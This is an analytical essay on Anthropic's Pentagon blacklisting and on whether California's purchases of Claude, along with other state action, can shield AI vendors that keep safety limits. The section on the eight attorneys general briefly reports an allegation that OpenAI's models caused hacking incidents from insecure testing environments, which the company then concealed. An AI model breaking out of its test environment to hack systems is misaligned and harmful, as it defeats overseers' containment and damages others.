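Spending by California's agencies could not make up for the wider losses that Anthropic alleged. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of 2026 revenue from work for the Pentagon was at risk. Rao wrote that the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A loss of $2 billion would be about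 140 times the middle estimate of what California's agencies spend.

Anthropic has also grown so much that neither government is a large customer. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, the company takes in $14.4 million in under two hours and the full $200 million in just over a day.

### Commercial demand and the courts

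Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter, when the company was blacklisted, and the third. Its reported first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The nine-month total of $33.2 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter.

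Anthropic might have grown faster without the blacklisting, so this growth doesn't show that it was harmless. Rao's estimate also assumed that the government's actions would stand and that some customers would read them as broadly as possible, but Judge Lin's injunction removed the broadest measures within a month. Even so, Anthropic's later difficulties seem to have had other causes. Mowshowitz blames the slower third-quarter growth mainly on Claude models that customers disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI.

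Investors were not deterred either. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. It ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The company had warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

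California's agreement added a customer, but it came too late to explain Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's reported annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by early June, according to Particle News. Newsom announced the agreement four weeks later. Commercial demand kept the company growing, and a federal court stopped the measures that most threatened that demand.

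Supporters of state protection can reply that its main value is in reassuring other buyers, not in the money. When a state buys from a blacklisted company, cautious buyers can see that another government's lawyers and security staff were comfortable with it. That might reassure a school district or a hospital, since the designation isn't evidence about whether Claude is safe for their own work. This is plausible, but no customer appears to have cited California as a reason for staying with Anthropic. Anthropic didn't make much of the state's support either. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Anthropic and Google declined to comment on Newsom's March order, while OpenAI praised it.

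State contracts could more easily replace lost federal revenue for a smaller vendor. Suppose a company with $30 million in annual sales makes software that searches video, and earns $10 million of that from the army. The army drops the company for refusing to add face recognition for crowds. One large state's police and transport agencies could plausibly replace most of the loss. But a company that size can't easily pay for two federal lawsuits, and a governor is less likely to notice its dispute.

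### How state help could affect a vendor's choice

Anthropic refused before California acted, so California's actions were not the reason. On February 27, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits. Newsom signed his order a month later, and the discounted sales began four months later.

State help could still influence the next vendor, but only if that vendor is already close to keeping its commitment. Suppose a vendor expects to lose $110 million by keeping a commitment, and would accept a loss of up to $100 million because of its reputation, its staff and its own beliefs. An extra $14 million in state sales reduces the expected loss to $96 million, so the vendor keeps the commitment. If it would accept a loss of only $80 million, the state sales don't change its decision.

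State support can also change a vendor's answer to the federal government only if the vendor expects that support before it answers. A company with a three-day deadline would have to guess whether a governor would support it, how soon, and whether the next governor would continue. California has published no findings from its review of federal designations so far, so a careful finance department would probably give very little weight to a promise of state support.

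OpenAI chose differently from Anthropic and, within hours of Anthropic's deadline, announced an agreement to supply the department's classified network. OpenAI said its contract allowed lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The wording it published tied those limits largely to existing law, which Amodei thought was inadequate on surveillance. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted lawful-use terms.

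These companies kept their access to military work and avoided a designation. They lost no state business by accepting, because California does not reward vendors for refusing and could not lawfully punish them for agreeing. State policy would therefore hardly affect a vendor's choice between accepting and refusing.

But accepting did not protect OpenAI from all federal pressure. On October 14 the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. A vendor that gives up a commitment to satisfy one department may still have to deal with another.

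### What the vendors say about state law

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but argued that AI progress would not "wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). It then backed stronger bills elsewhere, including a Massachusetts proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) describes this as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last.

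Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to override state law without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Under the full proposal (Anthropic, 2026), the federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. It could then override state law only on specific functions that Congress chose to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still face state lawsuits.

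OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, prefers what he calls reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws until they have in effect created a national standard that Congress could then adopt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned states against "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country". OpenAI had earlier pressed New York's governor to follow California's law instead of exceeding it. Forkast reports that in September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on AI-driven biological threats.

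The vendor that refused the Pentagon and one that accepted its terms therefore both support state AI laws, and both backed the Illinois audit requirement. They differ mainly on how far one state should go beyond the others. Each has commercial reasons for its view. Uniform laws are cheaper for a large developer to follow, while a company that already pays for extensive safety testing is at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to do the same.

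Lehane's warning would rule out state protection for limits on military use, and Anthropic hasn't asked for such protection. Its framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, but not surveillance or autonomous weapons. The framework would also bar the proposed federal agency from treating a developer worse for reasons unrelated to how its models perform in testing or how dangerous they are, which is relevant to a dispute like Anthropic's own. Anthropic wants Congress to provide this safeguard, which no state could impose on a federal agency.

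### Whether Washington moderated

Relations between Anthropic and the White House improved after Amodei visited in mid-April, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Newsom's order was two weeks old by then, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence. But Anthropic's new Mythos model gave officials a more obvious reason to talk, because it could find serious flaws in the software that governments depend on.

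Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, and in mid-June he posted that the Department of War had kicked Anthropic out "forever". At about the same time, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). California's agreement, announced two weeks later, did little to reduce the department's remaining leverage because most of the switch was already complete.

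The dispute did cause problems for the federal government, because the military itself relied on Claude. Hegseth allowed six months for the change to avoid disrupting critical operations, according to Fortune (2026), and by early March the military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. The White House responded mildly to Newsom's order. An official told Axios that the administration was "proud" of its AI framework and happy to discuss legislation consistent with it.

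Deterrence is hard to observe because an official who decides against blacklisting a second vendor has no reason to announce it. If the department never blacklists another AI company, California might deserve some credit, but so might Judge Lin. The department also has little reason to blacklist companies that accept its terms.

State protection could also make the federal government more aggressive. If states and private customers kept a vendor solvent and the threat of lost business stopped working, officials who wanted the product badly enough might turn to compulsion under the Defense Production Act. A valid federal order would be harder for the vendor to withstand than the loss of a customer. People who think elected national leaders should decide how the military uses lawful tools would also see harm in a state making federal pressure more expensive, because taxpayers in the other 49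 states would share the cost.

### What protecting a vendor could cost a state

The federal government does not appear to have retaliated against California for buying Claude, though its other disputes with the state would make retaliation hard to identify. California receives about $170 billion a year in federal funds. A 0.01% cut would cost it $17 million a year, more than the $14.4 million that the discount saves state agencies annually in the middle estimate. Courts would probably reverse an openly retaliatory cut, but a slow approval or a lost competitive grant is much harder to challenge.

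California's attorney general enforces SB 53 against Anthropic while the state's motor vehicle department relies on the company's product. In the middle estimate, the annual discount is more than 14 times the maximum fine under that law. This dependence can matter even if nobody acts corruptly, because officials who have trained thousands of staff on Claude may hope that the attorney general finds nothing wrong.

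Governments routinely manage similar conflicts, such as when they buy electricity from utilities whose prices they regulate. California also elects its attorney general separately from the governor. A second supplier is probably better protection. The Department of War reached the same conclusion about its own work, saying it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". A state that can move its work to another model within a few weeks can fine Anthropic without fearing a long disruption, though it also has less reason to defend the company.

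**Conflicting demands.** Bloomberg Government's opinion article *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) warned that the certification a vendor prepares for California may conflict with the terms the federal government demands. It predicted that the state's standards would start to govern access to contracts on July 28, which was only the deadline for recommendations. The conflict has not yet appeared, but it could arise over bias if the FTC treated an adjustment California wanted as deceptive. Open disclosure would usually satisfy both governments, though small companies would find the extra legal work hardest to afford.

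State protection could divide AI vendors along party lines. Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* presented the agreement as a Democratic governor expanding government use of Anthropic's AI while a Republican administration restricted it. If Democratic states bought Claude and Republican states bought from its rivals, every election would put some vendor's contracts at risk. Safety commitments would also start to look like party loyalty, making them harder for a president of the other party to accept. This division has not gone far, since Texas also takes part in Anthropic's cyber defence programme. But Anthropic and OpenAI now support rival networks of political spending groups in state elections, according to Tokmakov, so some officials who buy or regulate AI will be indebted to one of the companies.

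**Unwise commitments.** A state that protects a vendor for keeping a commitment relies on that commitment being wise. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare partly because Claude was not reliable enough. If later models made fewer mistakes than human crews, keeping the same limit could lead to more deaths among soldiers and civilians. State purchasing officials have no classified information and little military expertise to help them judge whether the limit is still wise.

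A company that keeps one commitment may still be careless in other ways. ABC News reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded by calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

California can answer that a vendor is entitled to set its own limits even if the state doesn't endorse them. This is a reasonable defence of buying Claude on its merits, but it gives the state no reason to pay extra for Claude or to make the limits permanent.

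### Eight attorneys general against OpenAI

States can put far more pressure on a vendor by suing it than by buying from it. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They alleged that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and exposing children to harm. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases.

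In its complaint, Arizona accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety and human oversight, and of hiding design features that encourage users to depend on the chatbot. Arizona also argues that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its testing environments and then concealing the hacking incidents its models caused. The states want civil penalties, data deletion, and court orders that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI until it adopts specific safeguards.

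The possible penalties are much larger than any state's software budget. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of a hypothetical 100,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges rarely impose penalties near the maximum, but a company has to plan for the possibility.

Suits like these can support safety commitments. A vendor that publishes a promise and quietly breaks it risks a deception claim in every state where it has customers, even where no frontier AI law applies. That risk would have given Anthropic a reason to be open about any retreat from its two limits. But the suits could also discourage vendors from making promises, since a company that makes no safety claims is harder to sue for deception.

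Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the eighth, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War under a Republican administration did not stop them from suing it. The suits concern children, consumers and security failures, so they offer little evidence about how the same officials would treat a dispute over military use.

### States that side with Washington

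States have these powers whether or not they favour safety commitments. Suppose a governor who agrees with Hegseth orders state agencies to stop buying from any company under a federal supply-chain risk designation. A designated vendor with 100,000 state seats at $20 a month would lose $24 million a year. The governor could argue, as California did, that the state was only choosing its own software. *Gould* would probably not help the vendor, because no federal AI statute is as sweeping as the labour law in that case.

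The First Amendment would give the vendor some protection. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas, lost his contract after criticising the county's commissioners. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government may not end a contractor's existing work in retaliation for speech on public matters. It did not decide whether a company bidding for new work has the same right. The governor could also say that the state objected to the vendor's contract terms and not its opinions, as the D.C. Circuit majority said of Hegseth.

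A hostile state attorney general could demand years of documents about a vendor's safety claims, and complying would be expensive even if no suit followed. A state could also try to scare off the vendor's private customers, though that would be riskier after *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop it. The decision would protect Anthropic from a state that threatened its customers, but it would also stop California from threatening companies that dropped Claude.

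Texas has already used its purchasing power against a company that set voluntary limits. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Citigroup began requiring retailers it served not to sell guns to people under 21 or to buyers who had not passed a background check. In 2021 Texas barred large public contracts with companies that discriminate against the gun industry. The state attorney general's office decided in January 2023 that Citigroup was discriminating, which shut the bank out of underwriting most of the state's municipal bonds.

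Citigroup kept the policy for more than two more years, then dropped it in June 2025, when the Trump administration was also pressing banks over customers they had turned away. The effects of the two pressures are hard to separate, but the bank held out longer against Texas alone than it did after the federal government joined in. An AI vendor whose limits offended both a state and the federal government could lose sales to both, while a supportive state could offset those losses only from its own budget.
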